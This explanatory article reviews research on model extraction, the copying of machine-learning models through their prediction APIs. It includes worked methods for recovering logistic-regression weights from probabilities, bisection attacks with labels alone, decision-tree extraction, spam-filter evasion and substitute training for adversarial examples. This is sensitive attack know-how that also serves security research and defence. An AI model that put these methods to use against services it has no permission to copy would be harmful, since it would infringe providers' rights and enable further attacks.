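# What makes a machine learning model easier to steal: detailed outputs, a known architecture and similar data

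## What is model extraction, and what can an attacker know beforehand?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. Training on examples sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Companies that pay to train a model often keep its weights secret and sell access through an API (a programming interface, usually reached over the internet). In each query, a customer sends an input and gets back the model's output. Someone who makes enough queries can use these input-output pairs as labelled examples to train another model.

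In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trace the earliest attack to 2005, when Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later. The model under attack is called the target model (or "victim" or "oracle"), the copy is the substitute model (or "surrogate", "knockoff" or "clone"), and the number of inputs the attacker can send is the query budget. For a given budget, the quality of the copy depends largely on how detailed the outputs are, what the attacker knows about the target's design, and how closely the attacker's inputs resemble the target's training data.

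### One extraction from start to finish

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out an early extraction against MetaMind, a commercial service that trained image classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They used their own account but had only the access an attacker would have. They never saw the model's weights or design, and each query returned only a single digit.

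They began by collecting inputs. One of their two starting sets was 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, ten of each. They chose a convolutional network for the substitute because that is the usual design for images. They then queried the target for a label on each drawing and trained the substitute on the 100 labeled drawings. This first copy classified 18.70% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

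The rest of the work went into finding better queries. For each picture *x* they computed how the substitute's score for the label would change with each pixel, and moved every pixel by a step of 0.1 up or down, following the sign of that change:

new *x* = *x* + 0.1 · sign(∂ score / ∂ *x*)

The attacker needs more examples where the output varies, because the boundaries between classes are likely to be there. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400. After the sixth round, accuracy reached 67.00%. The other starting set, 150 genuine MNIST test images, led to an accuracy of 81.20%.

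Both substitutes classify digits poorly, but Papernot and colleagues wanted them for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model errs while a person still recognises the digit. The standard methods for making these examples require a model's weights, and the attacker has only the substitute's weights. The target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the better substitute and 78.72% of those made with the worse one.

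### What counts as a good copy

Whether an extraction succeeds depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to develop it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to help prepare another attack, such as adversarial examples or membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

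The thief cares about accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. To compare thefts across tasks one can divide the substitute's accuracy by the target's, which gives the recovery ratio. For reconnaissance the more useful measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which substitute and target give the same output, right or wrong. Five photographs are enough to pull the two apart:

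| Photograph | True class | Target | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | cat | dog |
| 5 | cat | dog | cat |

The substitute is right on four of the five photographs, an accuracy of 80%, and the target on only three, so the recovery ratio is 1.33. That would satisfy an attacker who only wants an accurate model. But the two models agree only on photographs 2 and 3, a fidelity of 40%, so someone who studied this copy to find the target's mistakes would look in the wrong places. The difference is rarely this large in practice, because two good classifiers cannot disagree often. If each is right on 95% of inputs, they must agree on at least 90%. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their survey that measuring fidelity requires no true labels, so an attacker can do it with queries alone.

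A third measure, transferability, applies to adversarial examples. It is the share of examples made to fool the substitute that also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues concluded from their experiments that transferability does not correlate strongly with the substitute's accuracy, but their own figures are less clear. In a later test with nine differently designed substitutes, the most accurate one (82.81%) also had the highest transferability (75.74%), and the three least accurate had the three lowest, between 43% and 55%. A mediocre copy can be good enough for making adversarial examples, but a better one probably still helps.

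A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues treat it as the hardest realistic goal, harder than fidelity on a chosen set of inputs and much harder than accuracy. An attacker cannot recover the exact weights of common kinds of neural network from queries, because doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out changes none of the outputs.

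A substitute that learns from examples will normally fall short of equivalence too, since training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with an attacker who had the target's exact training set. Fidelity on test images was 93.4%, and it rose only to 93.7% when they also reproduced the random starting weights and the order of the examples. On adversarial examples, the same change raised fidelity from 67.1% to 73.6%. They interpret this as a limit on learned copies in general, but the fidelity a copy can reach depends on the task. On photographs of house numbers, where the target was 97.36% accurate, the same team's best substitute reached a fidelity of 97.61%. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) offer an explanation in *Attackers Can Do Better*: substitutes reproduce a target's correct outputs far more reliably than its errors,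 so a target that makes fewer errors is easier to match.

Even high-fidelity copies can disagree about individuals. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied models for several tasks, including predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by switching off a few random neurons. On the income task, with at most 3% of neurons off, between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. That share grows with the number of variants, which was 5,000 per setting, so a safer guide is the single most deviant variant, which conflicted on 8% to 10% of people. The variants were also all altered versions of one copy, and comparing separate extractions would have been a more direct test.

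### Outputs, architecture and data as scales

Attackers differ first in how much detail they get from the model's outputs. The least detailed output is the hard label, which names only the predicted class. Jagielski and colleagues list four more detailed kinds: the label with its score, the scores of the *k* most probable classes ("top-*k*"), the full probability vector with a number for every class, and the logits.

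Logits are the raw scores that a classifier's last layer computes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 3 and 0. Softmax gives 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the hard label is "cat". Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits therefore contain slightly more information than the probability vector, since they also include the overall level.

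*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations as another kind of output. One example is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. The service computes it from gradients, the rates at which the output changes. Language models have a similar range of outputs. Plain text amounts to one hard label per token (a word or piece of a word), and an API may add token probabilities or a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.

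Developers were using soft outputs on their own models long before anyone sold language models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton et al., 2015) introduced distillation, in which a small "student" network trains to reproduce the probability vectors of a large "teacher" network. A probability vector used this way is called a soft label. The developer divides all logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax to raise the smaller probabilities. With *T* = 2, the example above becomes 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, which gives the student a much stronger signal that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to *T* = 1 for use.

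An attacker cannot set the temperature inside someone else's API, but can get the same result from the full vector of probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues trained their substitutes this way with *T* = 1.5. The method does not work if the API returns only a hard label.

So the training step of an extraction can be identical to distillation. The two differ mostly in permission, and therefore in access, because a developer who distils a model usually has the teacher's weights and training data. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to attacks on AI, notes that many providers forbid customers to distil their models.

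The second factor, architecture, is the type, number and width of the network's layers, as distinct from its weights. The attacker may know it, for instance because the owner built on a public model and said so. More often the attacker guesses it from the task, as Papernot and colleagues did, or knows nothing about it and uses whatever architecture works. According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, researchers have tested most attacks on image classifiers using a substitute model with a different architecture from the target's, which suggests that knowing the target's architecture is not crucial.

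Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 review of attack designs ranks the attacker's data in four grades. The best is original data, which comes from the same source as the target's training set and is called in-distribution. The second grade is data from the same problem domain but another source, such as other photographs of the same kinds of object, and the third is real but unrelated data. Both are out-of-distribution. The lowest grade is data-free extraction, in which the attacker has no real data and generates every query. In one example from *Attackers Can Do Better*, the target was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker's inputs came from CIFAR-10 itself, a second collection called CINIC-10, or an image generator. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* argues that in-distribution data affects an attack's success more than other factors do, including the choice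 of queries.

The boundaries between these grades are blurry. When a researcher trains the target on half of a dataset and gives the attacker the other half, Oliynyk and colleagues count the attacker's half as original data, though the attacker has seen none of the training images. They count an attack as data-free if no real data is used to train the substitute, even if real images were used to build the generator that produced the queries. They acknowledge that both cases could reasonably be classified the other way.

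An attacker can be weak in one respect and strong in another. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target model's data, its internals or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the model images and trains a copy on the outputs. The paper reports a reasonable copy of an image analysis API for as little as $30. A follow-up study, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), points out that this attacker does have a complete probability vector for every query and a large, publicly available pre-trained network to build on.

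### Twenty-four kinds of attacker

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers into 24 combinations of three factors: data (four grades), output (hard labels, probabilities or explanations) and architecture (same as the target's or different). The most common combination, hard labels with unrelated data and a different architecture, has at most 11 papers. A quarter of the combinations have none, and more than half have three or fewer. None of the papers combined explanations with out-of-distribution real data.

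They had to do much of the sorting by inference, because only a small fraction of the papers state explicitly what their attacker knows, and some of those run experiments that don't match the description. No single measure appears in all 47 papers. The 12 that report transferability scores allowed alterations ranging in size from 0.01 to 0.9, and the size of the alteration can affect the score more than the extraction method does.

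The authors conclude that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination, which leaves only a small fraction that can be compared with one another. Even this rule may be too loose, since two papers in the same combination may attack targets of very different quality on different datasets. Rankings of the three factors based on headline numbers from separate papers are therefore unreliable. Experiments in which one team changes a single factor and holds the rest fixed are much better evidence. *Attackers Can Do Better* takes this approach, with 180 attack configurations against each of three targets, but all of them use hard labels, so the results don't show the effect of richer outputs.

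The grid also leaves out the weights an attacker starts from, which its makers consider a form of prior knowledge. Attackers rarely start from random weights. For image tasks, they commonly use a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so the network has already learned much about what photographs look like. If the target's training data resembles ImageNet, the attacker in effect has some similar data before sending the first query. The same is true of a "data-free" attack that relies on a pre-trained image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues wanted to record pre-training for each paper but could not, because 29 of the 47 papers do not specify which weights the substitute started from, and only seven report whether the target itself was pre-trained.

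## Why does a probability reveal more than a label?

A classifier with 200 classes has 200 possible labels, so one label carries at most log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits (one bit is the answer to one yes/no question). A probability vector from the same classifier contains 200 numbers that must sum to one, so 199 of them can vary freely. How many bits they hold depends on how precisely the service reports them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that two commercial prediction services, BigML and Amazon, gave confidence values to five decimal places and 16 significant digits, respectively. A number between 0 and 1 with five decimal places can take 100,001 values, so it carries at most about 16.6 bits. For a classifier with two classes, an attacker therefore gets at most 1 bit per query from labels and at most about 16.6 bits from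 probabilities with five decimal places.

These are upper limits. An attacker who is already 90% sure which of two labels will come back gains less than half a bit, on average, from seeing it. A query at the boundary between the classes, where both labels are equally likely, yields the full bit. Probabilities also carry less information than their maximum, because a confident classifier puts nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. Extra bits only help an attacker who can use them to work out the model's weights, though for some simple models this takes only school algebra.

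### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the most common two-class models. It multiplies each of the *d* input features by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and squeezes the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Here *w*·*x* stands for *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d. The predicted label is "yes" if *p* exceeds 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reverses the squeezing step:

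ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The attacker can compute the left side, known as the log-odds, from the service's output. On the right side, the attacker knows *x*, having chosen it, but not *w* or *b*. Each query gives one linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries determine them all, provided no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the target has two features, with weights *w* = (2, −1) and bias *b* = 0.5. Three queries are enough:

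| Query | Probability | Log-odds | Probability, two decimals | Log-odds from the rounded value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

At (0, 0) the log-odds equal *b*, so *b* = 0.5. At (1, 0) they equal *w*₁ + *b*, so *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. At (0, 1) they equal *w*₂ + *b*, so *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

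The rounded probabilities give *w* = (1.95, −0.98) and *b* = 0.49. The copy's decision boundary is the line *x*₂ = 1.99*x*₁ + 0.50, and the true boundary is *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.50, so the two models would classify very few inputs differently. Rounding does more harm when the target's probability is close to 0 or 1. At (3, 0) the true probability is 0.9985, which rounds to 1.00, and the log-odds of 1.00 are infinite. An attacker who receives rounded outputs should therefore choose inputs with probabilities near 0.5.

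Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regressions that they had trained on six two-class datasets. Using exactly *d* + 1 queries per model, the attack produced copies that gave the same labels as their targets on all tested inputs, both held-out data and random points from the whole input space. The probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost under $0.10 on Google's service at the time. The attacker can pick all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The price does not rise with the size of the training set.

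With more than two classes, logistic regression has a set of weights and a bias for each class. A model with *c* classes therefore has *c* · (*d* + 1) parameters, and each query returns *c* probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted a copy's parameters numerically until its probabilities matched the target's. On a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries gave 99.96% fidelity on test data and 530 gave 100%. The softmax version could need even fewer queries, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in *x*. With perfectly precise outputs, 106 queries would determine everything that affects the probabilities.

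All this assumes that the attacker knows which formula to solve. When the team instead fitted a neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons to the same target, fidelity was 99.5% after 5,300 queries. The copy was still good, but it was less faithful than the one made by solving the known formula and took ten times as many queries.

Some models compute their outputs directly from stored training examples, so those examples are among the unknowns an attacker must solve for. Tramèr and colleagues built one such model, a kernel logistic regression, from 20 images of handwritten digits, and assumed the attacker knew there were 20. They made 5,000 queries, each returning ten probabilities, and used the resulting 50,000 equations to recover pictures that clearly resembled individual training images.

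### The attack on Amazon

Amazon's service used logistic regression, and customers could not download their trained models. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own account and extracted them through the prediction interface. For a ten-class model of handwritten digits with 64 features, they needed 650 queries, which is 10 · (64 + 1). The extraction took 70 seconds and cost $0.07.

Amazon's default settings made its models harder to copy. The service cut each numeric feature, such as age, into ranges and gave each range its own weight, and the attacker did not know where the cuts were. But the output jumps when a value crosses from one range into the next, so the attacker could find each cut by varying one feature at a time. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features and counted those features as zero, which let the attacker write equations with a single unknown. Under these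 settings, copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15. The copies matched their targets on every tested input.

An obvious defence is to report fewer decimals. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of their multiclass models and found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. This fits the difference in information, since even a two-decimal probability can take 101 values, compared with two for a yes/no label.

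### When the service returns only labels

Eleven years earlier, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how a spammer could work out a filter's rules by sending it messages and seeing which ones got through. Their method works on any linear classifier, which outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. This includes a two-class logistic regression that returns only labels.

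The attacker starts with one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", and changes the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then keeps all other features fixed and uses bisection to search for the exact value at which the label flips, repeatedly querying the midpoint of the interval and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

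In the worked example, the model labels (0, 0) "yes" and (−1, 0) "no". The boundary between them is at *x*₁ = −0.25, and ten queries locate it to within about 0.001. The attacker then moves one unit from the boundary to the "yes" side, to (0.75, 0), and raises the second feature until the label changes to "no", at *x*₂ = 2. Two units of the second feature cancel one unit of the first, so the second weight is half as large as the first and has the opposite sign. With more features, the attacker repeats this last search for each one.

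The copy has weights *w* = (1, −0.5) and bias *b* = 0.25, whereas the target has (2, −1) and 0.5. More labels would not reveal the correct scale, because multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. It does change the probabilities. At (1, 0), the probability of "yes" is 0.92 for the target and 0.78 for the copy.

Jagielski and colleagues list Lowd and Meek's attack as functionally equivalent extraction, which is correct for a service that returns only labels. But the missing scale matters for some later attacks, such as membership inference, which they note benefits from a copy that closely matches the target's confidence.

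Bisection needs far fewer examples than random sampling. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats label-only extraction as a case of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. To find a boundary on a line with an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples, or on the order of log(1/ε) if it bisects. For an error rate of one in a thousand, random sampling takes roughly 1,000 examples and bisection roughly 10. With *d* features, both figures grow about *d*-fold under suitable assumptions about the data.

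No method can do much better with labels. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument that if a boundary could be in any of *n* places and each query returns one bit, finding it takes on the order of log *n* queries. By the same reasoning, determining a whole model's 41 parameters to ten binary digits each requires 410 bits, and therefore at least 410 yes/no labels. Forty-one precise probabilities can contain more than 410 bits.

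Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference. They tried Lowd and Meek's method and adaptive retraining, which works in rounds much like Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind. Adaptive retraining starts with random queries, then picks each new batch near the copy's decision boundary, where the copy is least certain. The figures below are averages over several datasets, and the percentages are fidelity on test inputs.

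| Target model | With probabilities | With labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% (adaptive retraining); about 2,050 queries for Lowd and Meek's method |
| Logistic regression with three or more classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

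An attacker who sees only labels needs somewhere between 20 and 100 times as many queries as one who sees probabilities. These ratios are rough, because the team set its query budgets as fixed multiples of the number of parameters. Probabilities also give the attacker a better copy. For the logistic regressions, that copy matches the target's confidence almost exactly.

Extracting a model from labels alone often cost only trivially more than extracting it with probabilities. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate that $0.09 worth of Amazon queries, about 900 at $0.0001 each, extracts most linear classifiers from labels alone. A defence they tested, in which the service randomly returns some wrong labels at a constant rate, raised the cost to $3.65. For a linear model with a few dozen features, withholding probabilities slows an attacker down but doesn't make the attack expensive.

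Yes/no features are harder for an attacker because the attacker cannot change them gradually to find the boundary. A spam filter with such features registers only whether each word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change such a filter's label is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight changes the label only when the weights of the message's other words add up almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination can take an enormous search.

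In experiments on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a spammer without access to the weights started from a legitimate email and changed it word by word into the intended spam, keeping each edit that the filter still let through. If a single edit failed, the attacker tried exchanging two changed words for one. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 119,000 queries against one type of filter and 261,000 against another. More than half the time, the result used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed to get past the filter. The method failed to start in 16% to 28% of runs because no swap of words between the two starting emails changed the label.

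If these filters had returned sufficiently precise probabilities, the spammer could have sent the original message once and then once more for each dictionary word, with that word added or removed. Those 23,001 queries would have been enough to calculate every word's weight by subtraction, and sorting the weights would have shown which disguise needed the fewest word changes. Finding that disguise from labels alone is intractable in general.

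### Decision trees: confidence values as leaf identifiers

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000, and each result determines the next test. The path ends at a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence value. As the attacker varies an input, the output stays constant until the input crosses into another leaf, and then it jumps, so the attacker has no equation to solve.

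In a decision tree, confidence values depend on the training examples that ended up in each leaf. They usually differ from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use them to identify leaves. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree over two features, size (0 to 100) and colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50, changes the size to 0 and then to 100, and sees a different confidence value each time. Bisection shows that the changes occur at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries the other colours, which all lead to other leaves. The first leaf therefore contains red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. Each new confidence value marks an unexplored leaf, and the attacker repeats the search from there until none are left.

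With labels alone, the attacker can miss whole leaves of a decision tree. Suppose a tree over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 outputs "yes" for 637 and "no" for everything else. It has three leaves: 1 to 636, 637, and 638 to 1,000. The tree labels both ends of the range "no", so bisection can't tell which half contains 637, and the attacker may have to try nearly every number. If the two "no" leaves have different confidence values, bisection finds both edges in about 20 queries.

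Black and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for an attacker who must recover the label of each of *n* points with *d* features. If every leaf of the tree has its own label and the number of leaves is small and fixed, the number of queries needed grows only like *d* + log *n*. For ordinary two-class trees, in which many leaves share a label, it can grow in proportion to *n*.

BigML let customers charge others for predictions from their decision trees. Tramèr and colleagues set up a 26-leaf tree for credit risk, then queried it from a second account. They recovered an exact description of its paths in 1,722 queries. A second version of the attack needed 1,150 queries and finished in under 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for BigML's responses.

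The second version exploited incomplete queries. If an input lacked the next feature the tree tested, BigML stopped, returned the confidence value for that point in the tree, and named the missing feature. An attacker could start with an empty query to learn which feature the tree tested first, then work down from the top. On a copy of a public BigML tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

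The top-down attack also helped when different leaves returned the same label and confidence. In a tree that predicted how people like their steak, 193 leaves shared 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The basic attack reached 92.45% fidelity on test data, while the top-down attack reached 100% with 4,013 queries.

Rounding the probabilities makes the weights extracted from a logistic regression slightly wrong, but with a decision tree it can make two leaves' confidence values identical, so the attacker can miss the split between them. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees tested, though two were no better protected until the service rounded to two decimals. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

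It was realistic for some time to assume that an attacker could see leaf identifiers, although *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) calls this a strong assumption. A pricing survey by Chandrasekaran and colleagues lists both Google and Microsoft as returning the exact leaf for decision trees and random forests, so an attacker there would not have needed to infer it from confidence values.

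It is less clear how much harder trees are to copy without identifiers, because Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only extraction of trees. They compared their method with an older label-only algorithm for trees with yes/no features. In the worst case, the number of queries the older algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of leaves, while theirs grows in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later adapted adaptive retraining to decision trees and report comparable efficiency from labels alone, perhaps because trees trained on real data rarely have a single "yes" among a thousand "no"s.

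## How much do probabilities help in copying a deep network?

Solving for the weights is practical when a model has a few hundred of them. VGG-16, an image network used in several experiments below, has more than 100 million. Attackers usually copy networks this large by training a substitute on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. They then use probabilities as training targets rather than as equations to solve, so probabilities help to the extent that a network learns better from them than from class names alone.

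### The training signal in a soft label

During training, the substitute computes its own probabilities *q* for each query, and a loss function measures how far they are from the target's output *y*. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

To reduce this loss, training pushes the substitute's logit for each class *k* in proportion to *y*ₖ − *q*ₖ. The logit goes up if the substitute gives the class too little probability and down if it gives too much.

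Suppose a bird classifier is torn between two sparrows, and the attacker's half-trained substitute isn't yet close to the right answer:

| | House sparrow | Tree sparrow | Crow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's probabilities | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Substitute's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Push from the probability vector | −0.09 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

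In training, the hard label "house sparrow" is the vector (1, 0, 0). Training on it raises the house sparrow's logit, which is already too high, and lowers the tree sparrow's, which is already too low. Only the crow's logit moves in the right direction. Other photographs can correct these errors, but the attacker has to use queries on them.

The probability vector shows that the target treats the two sparrows as similar and the crow as different. It also shows how close the photograph is to the boundary between the sparrows. The log-odds of house sparrow against tree sparrow are ln(0.51/0.47), or about 0.08, and they are zero at the boundary. A second photograph with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 would have log-odds of about 4.6. Both photographs get the same hard label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell which is closer to the boundary.

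A copy trained on soft labels is sometimes more accurate than its target. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy on the target's own training images, using the target's probability vectors as labels. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, the copy was 82.6% accurate and the target 78.8%. They attribute this to a regularising effect, in which soft labels discourage a network from fitting the quirks of individual examples. On their three other tasks, however, the same procedure gave copies slightly worse than the targets, with recovery ratios between 0.92 and 0.99.

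### Labels against probabilities on five tasks

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* compared the two kinds of output directly in 2019. Its targets were five image classifiers. Each was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on its own task.

The attacker followed the *Knockoff Nets* method. It sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 categories, and fine-tuned another pre-trained ResNet-34 on the outputs. The attacker therefore had the right architecture and good starting weights, but no images from the target's dataset. About 42% of the Caltech categories also appear in ImageNet, compared with 1% of the bird species and none of the classes in the other three tasks.

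The table gives each copy's accuracy, with the recovery ratio in brackets.

| Task | Classes | Target | Copy from probability vectors | Copy from hard labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-256 (objects and animals) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% (0.92) | 41.9% (0.56) |
| CUBS-200 (bird species) | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% (0.71) | 18.0% (0.23) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% (0.94) | 91.6% (0.93) |
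| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% (0.75) | 53.6% (0.57) |
| Diabetic5 (eye disease in retina scans) | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% (0.83) | 54.7% (0.77) |

Without the probabilities, the bird copy lost two thirds of its accuracy, and the traffic-sign copy lost less than one percentage point. These losses are meaningful only within the table, because comparing the label-only results with the paper's main experiment would exaggerate the effect. That experiment also used full probability vectors, but its recovery ratios were 0.91 for birds and 0.93 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.71 and 0.75 for full probabilities in the table.

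The paper attributes the pattern to the number of classes, because a hard label leaves out more information when there are more classes. That fits the results for the birds and the Caltech images. The paper describes the loss on the other three tasks as low or zero, but the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points, far more than the traffic-sign copy, which had four times as many classes.

Uneven coverage of the classes may be part of the reason. When the team sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 target, the target labelled relatively few of them "deer" or "horse", and the resulting copy was weakest on those two classes. An attacker with hard labels has only those few photographs as positive examples of a deer, whereas a probability vector includes a number for "deer" on every query, even when another class has the highest probability.

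Other experiments found smaller losses. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-34 trained on Caltech-256 with ImageNet photographs, up to 40,000 of them, and varied the detail of the output:

| Output | Copy's accuracy relative to a copy from full vectors |
| --- | --- |
| Hard label only | 0.76–0.84 |
| Two highest probabilities | 0.91 |
| Five highest probabilities | 0.96 |
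| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

These figures appear to be relative to the accuracy of a copy trained on full vectors. They can't be recovery ratios, because even that copy reached only 0.96 of this target's accuracy. The equivalent figure for Caltech-256 in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* is 41.9 / 68.5, or 0.61, so the penalty for seeing only labels was about twice as large there, even though that attacker made more queries. The reason is unclear.

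*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) ran the same kind of attack on VGG-16 targets with 50,000 queries. Returning only labels instead of probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 23.4 points on birds, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the 17.5-point loss in the other study. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of queries, and the loss evidently depends on such details as well as on the task.

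### When labels are enough

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found almost no difference between copying from labels and copying from probabilities. The attacker held a random part of the target's training data, between 1% and 100% of it, and queried the target with only that data. The team trained one copy on the target's probability vectors, one on its hard labels, and one on the dataset's true labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

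All three copies ended up about equally accurate. Probabilities didn't speed up training either, though they helped modestly when the attacker had little data, such as 5% of the training set. An attacker with plenty of in-distribution data therefore uses the target mainly to label that data.

The team repeated the comparison on CUBS-200 and Caltech-256 and again found the three kinds of label nearly equivalent. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* measured its largest losses on the same two tasks, so having many classes can't be enough to make probabilities valuable. The more important difference is that one attacker sent images the target had trained on, while the other sent general photographs from ImageNet.

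Another experiment on CIFAR-10 shows the effect of unfamiliar queries more directly. The attacker started with a small share of the training data and added other images until the query set was as large as the original training set.

| Attacker's data | Accuracy from hard labels | Accuracy from probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the training data, plus random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% of the training data, plus photographs of house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
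| 10% of the training data, plus random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

With 1% of the training data and images of pure noise, probabilities added about 21 points. That gain fell to 7 points with real photographs, even of the wrong subject, and to little more than 1 with a larger share of the training data. The gain was smaller still on MNLI, because even the nonsense sentences the team used as queries shared many common words with the real data.

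A network tends to be very confident about inputs it trained on, so its probabilities add little to the hard label. If it outputs (0.99, 0.007, 0.003), the gradient on each of the substitute's logits is within 0.01 of the gradient from the hard label, and training on either is almost the same. A bird classifier given a photograph of a teapot must still name a bird, so its label is close to arbitrary, but its probabilities may show which birds share the teapot's colours or outline. The substitute can use that information when it later sees real birds.

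The equivalence may not hold for an attacker who has new photographs from the same source as the training images. A network has often nearly memorised its training images and would probably be less certain about new ones, so its probabilities might be more useful to that attacker. The comparison also measured accuracy, not fidelity, and true labels contain no information about the target's mistakes.

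The experiments suggest that probabilities matter most when the target has many classes and the queries look unlike its training data. The traffic-sign result doesn't fit this pattern well, because the attacker did almost as well with labels alone even though the target had 43 classes and the ImageNet queries included no traffic-sign categories. The task may be easy, given that the target was 98.1% accurate. None of these experiments varied only the number of classes, so they can't separate its effect from that of the task's difficulty.

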